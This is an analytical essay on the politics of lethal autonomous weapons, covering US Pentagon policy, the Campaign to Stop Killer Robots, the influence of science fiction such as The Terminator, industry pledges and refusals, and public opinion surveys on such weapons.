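Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them. The directive's testing standard answers some of the doubts about Arkin's argument in principle, but the public cannot see the results.

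On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that commanders can monitor and correct. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policymaking, told Breaking Defense that the department could meet the deadline if it made only modest changes. The Senate Armed Services Committee was also trying to put the directive's central rule into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon alone could no longer drop that requirement.

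This leaves open who is responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. The directive requires those who order or operate an attack to act with "appropriate care", and Arkin holds that a human must always bear responsibility. But the directive also includes coding errors and enemy jamming among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. If such a failure leads a munition to kill stretcher bearers, everyone involved may have taken appropriate care. The political scientist Heather Roff warned in Popular Science that "suddenly everything becomes an accident".

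### The 2018 paper and Russia's legal argument

In a working paper for the Geneva expert group in March 2018, the United States set out the humanitarian benefits it expected from this technology. Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves if they missed, leaving fewer explosives for civilians to find. Software could show commanders where civilians were and estimate the effects of a strike. Automated targeting could make attacks more accurate, and robots could give troops time to examine a possible threat before shooting.

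These benefits are plausible, and some already exist, but most do not depend on a weapon selecting its own target. A bomb can disarm itself after a pilot has chosen what to hit, and a map of where civilians are is most useful to a person who is deciding whether to attack. The paper makes a good case against banning automation in weapons generally, which the ICRC does not propose, but a much weaker case against requiring people to choose the targets.

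Arkin acknowledged the objection that a government may also fight more often if its own troops face less risk. Suppose that each attack with older weapons kills four civilians on average, and autonomous weapons reduce this to two. If the army then attacks more than twice as often, more civilians die in total. With a 90 per cent reduction, the total would rise only if the army attacked more than ten times as often. Nobody knows how governments would respond, so neither side can use this arithmetic to prove its case. But even if Arkin showed that autonomous weapons kill fewer people per attack, as he hopes to, that would not be enough to prove that a ban would lead to more deaths.

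Russia has told the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no additions. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. States that belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and commanders answer for the attacks they order. On this view, a ban is unnecessary because it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot meet these rules, and there is no need to ban one that can. Russia has also complained that diplomats are discussing weapons without any working examples.

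This argument assumes that governments agree on what the rules require, but they disagree about how much a commander must know at the moment of an attack, which is the question that autonomous weapons raise. Asaro thinks the law already requires a person to make the decision, while Russia would let each state choose the form of human control. Each government also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so a lenient reading of the rules may go unchallenged.

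The existing rules do even less to prevent a flash war. If two armies' munitions destroy both sides' radars within a few minutes, every strike may be lawful, since a radar is a military target and there may be no civilians nearby. Humanitarian law limits how armies fight, but it has no rule about how quickly they may escalate.

### Rivals who do not abstain

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that a country which gives them up will face enemies who have not. The White House claimed in its June memorandum that America's competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it named no country or weapon. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military says in its revised targeting doctrine that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force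 to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Cost has become another reason for autonomous weapons. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An internal memo of 30 November says the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This is a strong reason to buy drones but a weaker one to let them choose targets, because cheap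 drones can also be flown by human pilots at low cost.

The competition argument is strongest against one country giving up the weapons alone. If two rivals would both prefer that neither had them, but each most fears being the only one without them, both will build them and be worse off than if they had trusted each other. A treaty could help if each could check whether the other was complying. An opponent of a treaty therefore also has to argue either that compliance can't be checked, as Anderson and Waxman believe, or that his own side will win the race. The White House memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", and a government that expects one has little reason to accept limits even if inspections would work.

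Recent experience with mines supports the sceptics. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had kept to the Mine Ban Treaty for years, but in 2025 they gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure if the main military powers did not join it.

Competition would also make a flash war possible, because each commander switches to automatic fire when he expects the other to do so. The argument is therefore awkward for people who consider the fear of machines misplaced. It counters the fear that robots will rebel, but it gives everyone else a reason to expect that armies will automate decisions they would have preferred to make themselves.

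## How campaigners and technologists turned fear into demands for a ban

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, began warning the public about armed robots in August 2007, after the US military had sent the first ones to Iraq. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) quotes his *Guardian* article, in which he complained that people were about to let machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" make decisions about human life. He expected falling prices to cause an arms race and called for international legislation and a code of ethics.

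Sharkey thought robots were dangerous because they lacked intelligence, unlike Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, whose intelligence makes it a threat. An article about his views in Scientific American gave a cow in a barnyard as an example of something computers still could not pick out. He thought it was the military that believed in film robots, and in 2009 he told a reporter that it had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009).

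Sharkey at first called only for a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war. His argument would no longer apply if engineers built weapons that could comply. The programmers of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had relied on the same kind of argument in the 1980s.

In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall that since the early 2000s every branch of the US forces had planned for weapons able to select their own targets, but governments had never discussed the consequences with each other. The four founders asked for such a discussion in ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), suggesting that it cover the risk that robots would make wars easier to start, limits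 on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and bans on nuclear-armed robots and robot weapons in space. They also proposed prohibiting armed autonomous systems, arguing that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. Unlike Sharkey's earlier demand, this proposal did not depend on how well the machines worked.

The fear of rule by machines appeared a year later, in a statement that most participants at an ICRAC workshop in Berlin endorsed. Nearly all of the statement concerns the pace of war, stability between states and responsibility for war crimes, but at the end the signatories hoped that arms control might help prevent "the nightmare, so often foretold, of the loss of human control" over security and war. One signatory was Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had led many of CPSR's discussions.

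Journalists enjoyed the subject, partly because Sharkey was also a judge on the television programme *Robot Wars*. When he warned that terrorists might use armed robots, the headline of The Register's *AI prof* (2008) read "The robot terrorists are coming! Aiee!" The Register (2010) remarked in its report on the Berlin workshop that nobody serious had paid any attention to his "robofear".

### "You don't need a norm for science fiction"

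Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how large advocacy organisations choose their causes in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). In a preview on the blog Duck of Minerva, she wrote that academics had been raising concerns about autonomous weapons since 2004 and that these organisations had ignored them for over seven years. When asked about the weapons in 2009, many leading figures in humanitarian disarmament seemed amused, and one said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." They pointed out that other dangers in war zones were far more serious and that nobody had yet developed or used autonomous weapons.

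Fiction was therefore an obstacle at first. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter went further and argued that the organisations turned ICRAC down because they worried that critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. But their other two reasons would have applied even without the films. A group with a small budget can reasonably postpone work on a weapon that isn't yet killing people when it already has a list of others that are.

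Carpenter thinks the change came from a few well-connected organisations, which decide which causes the others will consider serious. The others wait for them because they have limited money and attention. Late in 2011 the president of the ICRC acknowledged the ethical problem in a speech. Article 36 then became the first non-governmental organisation (NGO) to call for a ban, and Human Rights Watch followed with *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. Carpenter contrasts this with depleted uranium ammunition, which never attracted the same attention even though people had opposed it for longer and blamed it for harming thousands.

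*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) gives more weight to individual careers. Campaign staff often move between organisations and take their contacts and skills with them. When one campaign ends, they look for another that suits their expertise and compete to be the first to take it up. Autonomous weapons were otherwise an unpromising choice. They had no victims and no government sponsor, and campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosives in towns already took up activists' time.

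The campaign's early history is consistent with both accounts. Representatives of seven NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, established the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012, according to its *Campaign launch* (2013). This complicates the usual story that Human Rights Watch published a report and others joined, because the report came out a month later. Human Rights Watch's decision to take part may have mattered more than anything in the report. Several members of the coalition had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

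Neither explanation requires a frightened public. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter wrote that the public was barely aware of autonomous weapons. But fear did motivate some of the founders. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, learned about research on autonomous weapons while writing an article about drones. She said she was "completely horrified" and terrified that robots might attack and kill people on their own, which is a fear of automated war rather than of rule by machines.

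### The conference before the launch

*Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) records what some 65 campaigners from 30 organisations discussed in London on 22 April 2013, the day before the campaign's public launch. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign. Her record is unusually useful because the campaigners were mostly talking to each other about what would work.

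Sharkey gave them six reasons to oppose the weapons, none of which involved machines turning on their makers. Robots could not tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and nobody could hold a robot accountable. Wars in which the attacker lost no soldiers would still kill civilians. The weapons would spread quickly. Finally, swarms running secret programs would meet on the battlefield, and because nobody could predict how the programs would interact, they might start a conflict by accident. Others later called a similar danger flash war.

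Steve Goose, also of Human Rights Watch, expected the moral argument to win. He connected it with the "ugh" factor, people's reaction when they realise that no human would be involved in the decision to shoot. He said the campaigners against blinding lasers had seen the same reaction, even though no fictional equivalent of Skynet had taught the public to fear those weapons.

Goose also admitted that the campaign would probably not stop the trend towards more autonomy, and could only make governments draw a line before people disappeared from the decision altogether. The participants were sympathetic to the campaign but still found that line hard to draw. They agreed that humans must control attacks, but they also accepted that ships need automatic defences against missiles. Several noted that a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on adds little to the process. Richard Moyes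 of Article 36 also reported a worry that the campaign might seem to approve of some weapons by prohibiting others.

Most people at the communications workshop liked the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", which they found powerful and confrontational. A few found the logo boring and wanted something more futuristic. The organisers had no photographs of victims or of the weapon itself, but the workshop's report acknowledged that "in a way science fiction has done that for us", because everyone already has an idea of what a killer robot looks like.

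The next day a friendly-looking humanoid robot crossed Parliament Square and handed out stickers. The campaign called for a treaty, supported by national laws, banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

Governments responded quickly. They debated Christof Heyns's report at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, and that November the parties to the CCW agreed by consensus to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. When that meeting ended, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the group had achieved its first demand, an international discussion. The campaign deserves some of the credit, since nobody had managed this in the years when ICRAC worked alone. But agreeing to talk required almost nothing of governments, and those that meant to build such weapons could attend the meeting and go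 on building them.

### Who brought the Terminator to Geneva

At the expert meeting in May 2014, the roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a legal expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons. The *Wall Street Journal* illustrated its report on the meeting with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used one from *The Terminator*. A writer for *Forbes* had already complained of scaremongering.

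Carpenter, who was there, answered in *The SkyNet factor* that no campaigner had mentioned either film while addressing the delegates. The speakers who did were defending the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical. She also denied that the campaign's name had caused the press coverage, since reporters were using Terminators to illustrate stories about military robots as early as 2007, six years before the campaign's launch. She wrote that the campaigners adopted "killer robots" because they were going to hear it anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, told her that science fiction was "the elephant in the room" and that it was best to mention it and then move on to the real world.

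The coverage of *Losing Humanity* supports her point about the press. In its release, Human Rights Watch wrote of "fully autonomous weapons" that were "sometimes called" killer robots. The same day, Smith's (2012) news report, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, began with "Hollywood-style robots" and attributed the warning about them to campaigners. Two weeks later, Sharkey (2012) tried to correct the impression in a *Guardian* article, *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*. But he also referred to science fiction when he wrote that the report contained "not even a whiff of Skynet".

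Her defence is too generous when it attributes the film references in campaigners' opinion articles to newspaper editors, who usually write the headlines. The bibliography of her own later article lists two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The first appeared on the campaign's website and the second on that of Human Rights Watch, a week before the Geneva meeting, so no newspaper editor chose their titles. The campaign used film robots to attract readers to its publicity but kept them out of its legal arguments because they would have done harm there.

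That later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016), is the most careful study of the question. Many scholars had asserted that popular culture influences policy, but few had observed people at work to find out. Carpenter interviewed leading advocates at length and attended the campaign's main events as a participant observer. She found that campaigners joked about science fiction among themselves but kept it out of their official documents. In her judgement, fiction did not cause their activism, but it did make it easier for opposing groups to talk to each other, presumably because campaigners and army lawyers alike knew films such as *The Terminator*. It could also hinder the campaign, as it had in 2009, when the word "robots" led experienced people to dismiss the issue.

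Carpenter has good evidence of how campaigners used films in conversation, because she could see it for herself. It is harder to learn from interviews what first moved them to campaign. People whose opponents accuse them of hype have a reason to deny that films influenced them, and they may not know whether films did. Her conclusion is still likely, because the founders can name other causes. ICRAC's members had read the Pentagon's plans, Williams had been writing about drones, and the people from the landmine campaign knew how to get a weapon banned.

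Her finding also concerns only the activists. Even if fiction did little to create the campaign, it may have affected which weapons the campaign's audience imagined. Bode and Huelss think the futuristic picture draws attention away from the automation that armies are gradually adding to their weapons.

### From a ban to a treaty that also regulates

For years the campaign would not consider anything less than a ban. The London conference listed the claim that restrictions make more sense than a ban among the opponents' arguments that campaigners needed to answer. Human Rights Watch (2016) maintained that only an absolute ban could address all its concerns. The following month, Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) called the weapons "the number one future threat to civilians". The same article described nuclear weapons as the gravest risk to the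 planet's survival, so the organisation was not yet presenting killer robots as a danger to the species. In February 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) still said that the coalition's goal "has not changed since its inception".

Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now asks for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". Under such a treaty, an army could, for instance, keep its radar-hunting munitions if it restricted where and for how long they searched.

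The earlier demand for a total ban concerned weapons that did not yet exist. *Losing Humanity* cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, and campaigners could call for a ban without saying much about the automatic systems that armies already owned. Participants in the Berlin workshop had recognized in 2010 that these existing systems made a ban harder to define. They wanted to prohibit armed autonomous robots and only restrict remotely operated ones, but they accepted that negotiators might exempt automatic systems that had long been in use or that protected people from immediate threats. Such an exemption requires rules on how the exempt weapons may be used, which starts to turn the ban into regulation.

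The campaign also changed its reasons for seeking a ban. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer examine the argument that the weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from fighters. Arguments about indiscriminate harm had worked against landmines and cluster munitions, so veterans of those campaigns naturally used them again. But software, unlike a mine, might eventually be able to make that distinction. If this is the only objection to autonomous weapons, they become acceptable as soon as they can do so. Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners put human dignity first.

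Sharkey's early demand had the weakness they describe, because he would have lifted the ban once the weapons complied with the law. The campaigners had seen part of the problem by 2013. Participants in Asaro's workshop in London found it hard to answer the argument that precise robots might protect civilians, and concluded that the campaign would have a stronger case if it argued from rights. Even so, distinction came first on Sharkey's list that day, and it remained prominent in the campaign's case for years.

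Today the coalition speaks of "digital dehumanisation", by which it means treating people as patterns of data. Better software would not remove this objection, though it applies much less to a munition that looks for radars. A campaign that mainly objects to machines sorting and killing people can therefore call for a ban on weapons aimed at people and regulation of those aimed at equipment, a division the ICRC proposed in 2021. The coalition also had other reasons to change its demand. *Passing the Baton*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of a change of coordinator, reported growing "momentum towards regulation" among countries frustrated by the lack of progress.

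The campaign has also widened its concerns beyond war. A later Human Rights Watch report covers human rights law because the organization expects police forces to use the weapons too. ICRAC's members and the lawyers at the London conference had wanted this wider scope from the start. It brings the campaign's concerns closer to the fear that a few people could rule through armed machines.

### Engineers who refused

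Campaigners sought out scientists. Stuart Russell recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he got involved after Human Rights Watch emailed him. He does not object to all military research, and thinks scientists have some obligation to help those willing to die to protect them. In August 2014, the Canadian manufacturer Clearpath Robotics became the first private company to endorse the ban (Clearpath Robotics, 2014). Those who signed the open letters of 2015 and 2017 asked governments to act but promised nothing themselves.

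In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge in which more than 2,000 individuals and over 150 companies and organisations, among them Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. They argued on moral grounds that nobody should delegate the decision to take a life to a machine, and on practical grounds that such weapons would destabilise every country. They added that the weapons could become instruments of violence and oppression, especially when combined with surveillance. The pledge thus drew on fears of automated war and of rule by a few, but did not mention machines that escape human command.

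Long before 2018, *No Evil Robots*, a web page hosted by the computing science department of Simon Fraser University in Canada, urged people not to build armed robots so that "they can't take over the world". The page may have been half joking. By 2018, the professionals who wanted governments to listen had dropped this argument, perhaps for the same reason that campaigners kept *The Terminator* out of their speeches.

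Most of those who signed the pledge gave up little by doing so, since few of them made weapons or had been asked to. Google's staff had more at stake. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video for human analysts to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology.

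Maven was a decision-support system and did not choose targets. Managers had told employees that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the employees answered that once the armed forces had it, they could easily use it to help with both. Members of ICRAC, including Suchman, organised a letter from academics warning that if commanders came to trust the software, it would be a short step to letting the drones fire by themselves. The employees objected more broadly to helping kill people at all, an objection that would have applied equally to software for a piloted bomber.

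Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles under which it would not develop AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. This limit went further than anything the campaign had asked for, because it covered weapons with a person in the loop as well as those without. Google removed it in February 2025. Two executives, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Hassabis had supported the 2015 and 2017 letters and the 2018 pledge. The new policy does not contradict the pledge, because a company can sell a great deal to an army without building an autonomous weapon, but it left the company with only the pledge's narrower promise.

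Other technologists refused because they did not trust the technology. One, writing in NBC News' *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, called it powerful but unreliable, and after taking part in a protest joined ICRAC and the campaign's delegation to the UN. Yoshua Bengio had a professional concern, warning in 2017 that turning AI into weapons could hold back its good applications, Fortune reported.

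In early 2026 a dispute with the US government tested the limits that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had set on the use of its AI. According to *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, which is not a neutral source, Anthropic refused to allow its use in weapons that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. The government had begun to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their products. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", and the department soon signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted the new condition. Human Rights Watch also wrote that a Pentagon memo on AI, issued in January, had apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the directive that contains this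 phrase was still in place in June, when President Trump ordered the department to update it.

Anthropic's line, as Human Rights Watch describes it, is almost word for word the campaign's original one. It rules out what people fear in automated war, a machine that kills with nobody involved. It would permit a weapon that waited for a soldier's approval, even if the soldier had one second to decide or worked for a dictator.

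The condition "any lawful use" also does little to limit autonomous weapons, because no treaty forbids them as such and the Pentagon's directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. A supplier that accepts the condition lets the government decide whether to use its software in such weapons. A supplier can refuse and keep its own software out of a weapon, but the Pentagon quickly found another supplier when one did.

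## Does fear of killer robots explain public opposition?

Campaigners cite opinion polls to show that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience. Some of their critics think the polls only show what people have learned from films. Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction, raises this possibility in a book passage quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018). He is "continually struck" by how much the Terminator films influence the debate, and he asks whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made them.

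People might oppose autonomous weapons because a film frightened them, because the phrase "killer robots" frightened them, or because they have objections of their own. An ordinary poll can't separate these explanations, since it only measures how many people are opposed. Researchers have therefore run survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different wording or information and compare the answers.

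### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The mildest uses included analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

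That system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents in China and Taiwan were more accepting of military AI overall, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. The wording may also have raised the weapon's ratings, because it described a defensive system that hits enemy units. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral objections to lethal autonomy would be more closely tied to people's answers if the question described an offensive weapon.

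Americans gave less favourable answers when pollsters asked them to choose a side. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48 per cent opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a poll of 1,976 adults taken on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In that poll, 49 per cent wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment.

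In early March, 66 per cent of 2,200 adults thought the armed forces should have safeguards against using AI for mass surveillance at home and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026). The group campaigns on AI policy. Its question also combined two issues, so someone who cared only about surveillance would have answered yes.

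The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned earlier polls, which found clear majorities supporting its position. Ipsos surveyed more than 25 countries in 2018 and again in 2020–21. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 61 per cent of respondents in the 2018 poll opposed fully autonomous weapons, and that most of these opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable. In October 2019 YouGov found that 73 per cent of respondents in ten EU countries wanted their government to work towards an international ban. The YouGov question was about a treaty, though, and someone who wants every country to give up a weapon may still want their own army to have it if the others refuse.

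### Carpenter's survey and the campaign's name

Charli Carpenter, whose interviews with campaigners suggested that films had not caused their activism, also asked what had influenced the public. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted from 10 to 12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the campaign's launch. It found that 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were "strongly" opposed, and 53 per cent supported the campaign for a ban.

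Carpenter varied the wording of her survey to test whether the campaign's language had frightened people. She asked half the respondents about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the question about the ban, one version referred to "killer robots" and the other to "fully autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference to the answers. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, she concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern and had not manufactured it.

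This is good evidence that the name didn't create the majority, but it can't rule out a small effect. The survey's margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample and about 7 points for a comparison between two halves of it. If the words "killer robots" had turned four or five people in every hundred against the weapons, Carpenter could not have told this apart from chance. The milder version of her first question also contained the word "robotic", which may already have made some people think of a film.

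She also asked people to explain their answers. In the roughly 500 comments she had coded by then, opponents' most common reason was that machines can't judge a situation as well as a human can. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or the possibility of error. A significant number called the idea terrifying, frightening or repulsive, but they often feared something specific. One respondent found the idea nightmarish because it meant "surrendering all consideration of right and wrong", which is close to Human Rights Watch's moral case. Another, who was unsure, thought there was "too much room for error" before adding, "Or the terminator in real life."

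Opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than in the general public, and highest among troops on active duty. This finding is shaky because a sample of 1,000 can't include many serving soldiers. If it is right, it counts against the theory that films cause the opposition, because soldiers watch the same films as everyone else and know more about weapons.

Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. According to Carpenter's article on Duck of Minerva, hardly any of the public expected autonomous weapons to reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. This was Ronald Arkin's main argument for the weapons, but supporters had evidently not heard it.

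### Reminding people of the films

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly in a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to the weapons, the half asked about films first should have been more opposed.

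Answering questions about films first did not make respondents more opposed by a statistically significant amount, and the label "killer robots" again made no significant difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and the gap was wider among those who had just answered the film questions. The effect appeared only in the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter think this group is too small to explain the whole country's attitudes, and they note that few respondents mentioned science fiction when giving their reasons.

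Heavy viewers oppose the weapons more, but they may also differ from other people in age, politics or interest in technology, and any of these could explain the difference. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because a viewer's traits did not determine which questions came first. Still, researchers who look for effects in several subgroups will sometimes find one by chance, and this result would be more convincing if another team had repeated it. This study and Carpenter's first one may also be two analyses of the same interviews rather than independent studies, since both used 1,000 Americans and tested the same label.

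A larger difficulty is that a reminder can only bring back what people already know. By 2013 *The Terminator* was nearly 30 years old, and even people who had never seen it knew what it was about. If it had made the whole population slightly more suspicious of armed machines, both halves of the sample would have brought that suspicion to the survey, and the experiment would not have detected the film's effect. Young and Carpenter showed that opposition doesn't depend on having a film freshly in mind, but they could not show how people would feel in a country that had never had such films.

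### Helpful robots

Fiction has also produced many armed or dangerous robots that audiences like. R2-D2 fights alongside the heroes of *Star Wars*, and Data, an android officer in *Star Trek*, carries a weapon. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine of the same model as the killer in the first film protects a boy and then has itself destroyed for humanity's sake. If people simply learned their attitudes from film robots, these characters should have made them more relaxed about arming machines.

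Watching a robot film can make robots seem less strange. Appel, a psychologist at the University of Koblenz-Landau, and his co-authors showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who watched the robot film felt afterwards that they understood humanoids better. Several American surveys have also found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to artificial intelligence, gene editing and robotic space probes.

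Frightening characters may leave a deeper impression than friendly ones, or viewers may learn something from the friendly ones that also counts against autonomous weapons. Data and the reformed Terminator are safe to have around because they come to care about people, or at least behave as if they do. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a machine that cares about nobody should not carry a gun. This would explain how science fiction fans could like AI and still oppose autonomous weapons, even though they have presumably seen more helpful robots than anyone else. But in that case fans would have taken an argument from the films as well as a fear, and opponents of the weapons make the same argument without mentioning films.

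### Horowitz's scenarios

Carpenter had asked about the weapons without describing how an army might use them. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a similar question and found slightly weaker opposition, with 48 per cent opposed and 38 per cent in favour. His sample was made up of people who were easy to recruit online. He gave other respondents various scenarios. When the weapons were for attack and worked no better than the alternatives, 41 per cent supported them. When they protected American troops and worked better, 61 per cent did, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience that the Martens clause refers to.

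Carpenter objected to this conclusion in a published reply, writing that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer". She argued that pollsters can get almost any answer by telling people that a weapon is necessary and effective, just as people become more willing to accept torture when told that it will reveal where a bomb is hidden. Horowitz's scenarios had also described possible advantages of the weapons but no malfunctions or dead civilians. She also argued that the Martens clause concerns what people think is right, which may differ from what they would accept in an emergency.

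Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He defended using scenarios because most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled opinion until a politician or campaigner gives them a reason to form one. A survey that supplies such reasons, he argued, shows how a real debate might change people's minds. He added that a question without a scenario isn't neutral either, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones even if their autonomy isn't the reason. And people often struggle to put moral attitudes into words, so their written explanations may be unreliable. He had left out a scenario in which autonomous weapons performed worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed them, and he suspected that such a scenario would only have increased the opposition.

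Carpenter and Horowitz were both right about what their own surveys could measure. Carpenter's question is a better guide to what people think before they hear any arguments, and Horowitz's is a better guide to how opinion might change if a government argued for the weapons. But Horowitz tested only arguments in favour of the weapons, so his survey could not measure how far opposing arguments would turn people against them.

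His result also bears on fear, although he did not design the study to test it. Support was higher when the weapons worked better and protected troops, whereas people who expect armed machines to turn on their owners should find a more effective machine more frightening. At least some of the people who would otherwise have objected must therefore have had a different concern, such as whether the weapons were worth having.

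Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, later included a drawback of the kind that Horowitz had omitted, the risk that the weapons would hit the wrong targets. In their experiment, information about this risk affected support in similar ways in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, although Chinese respondents were more supportive throughout. The researchers also varied the enemy, because earlier studies had often used terrorists, whom people may be more willing to see killed. Support did not differ significantly between a terrorist group and an aggressive state. Since reactions to the risk were so similar across countries, the American results on this point may hold more widely, though the study covered only four countries.

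### Two majorities from one public

When Gallup asked in a second question in 2025 whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons if other nations did so first, support rose from 39 to 53 per cent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defence officials describe the competition with China in the same way.

Among 100 people who match Gallup's figures, 39 support the weapons, 48 oppose them and 13 have no opinion when the question mentions no rival. If a rival has the weapons, 53 support them. If none of the original 39 changed their minds, the 14 new supporters came from the other two groups. At most 13 of them previously had no opinion, so between 1 and 14 were opponents. The remaining 34 to 47 opponents still did not support the weapons.

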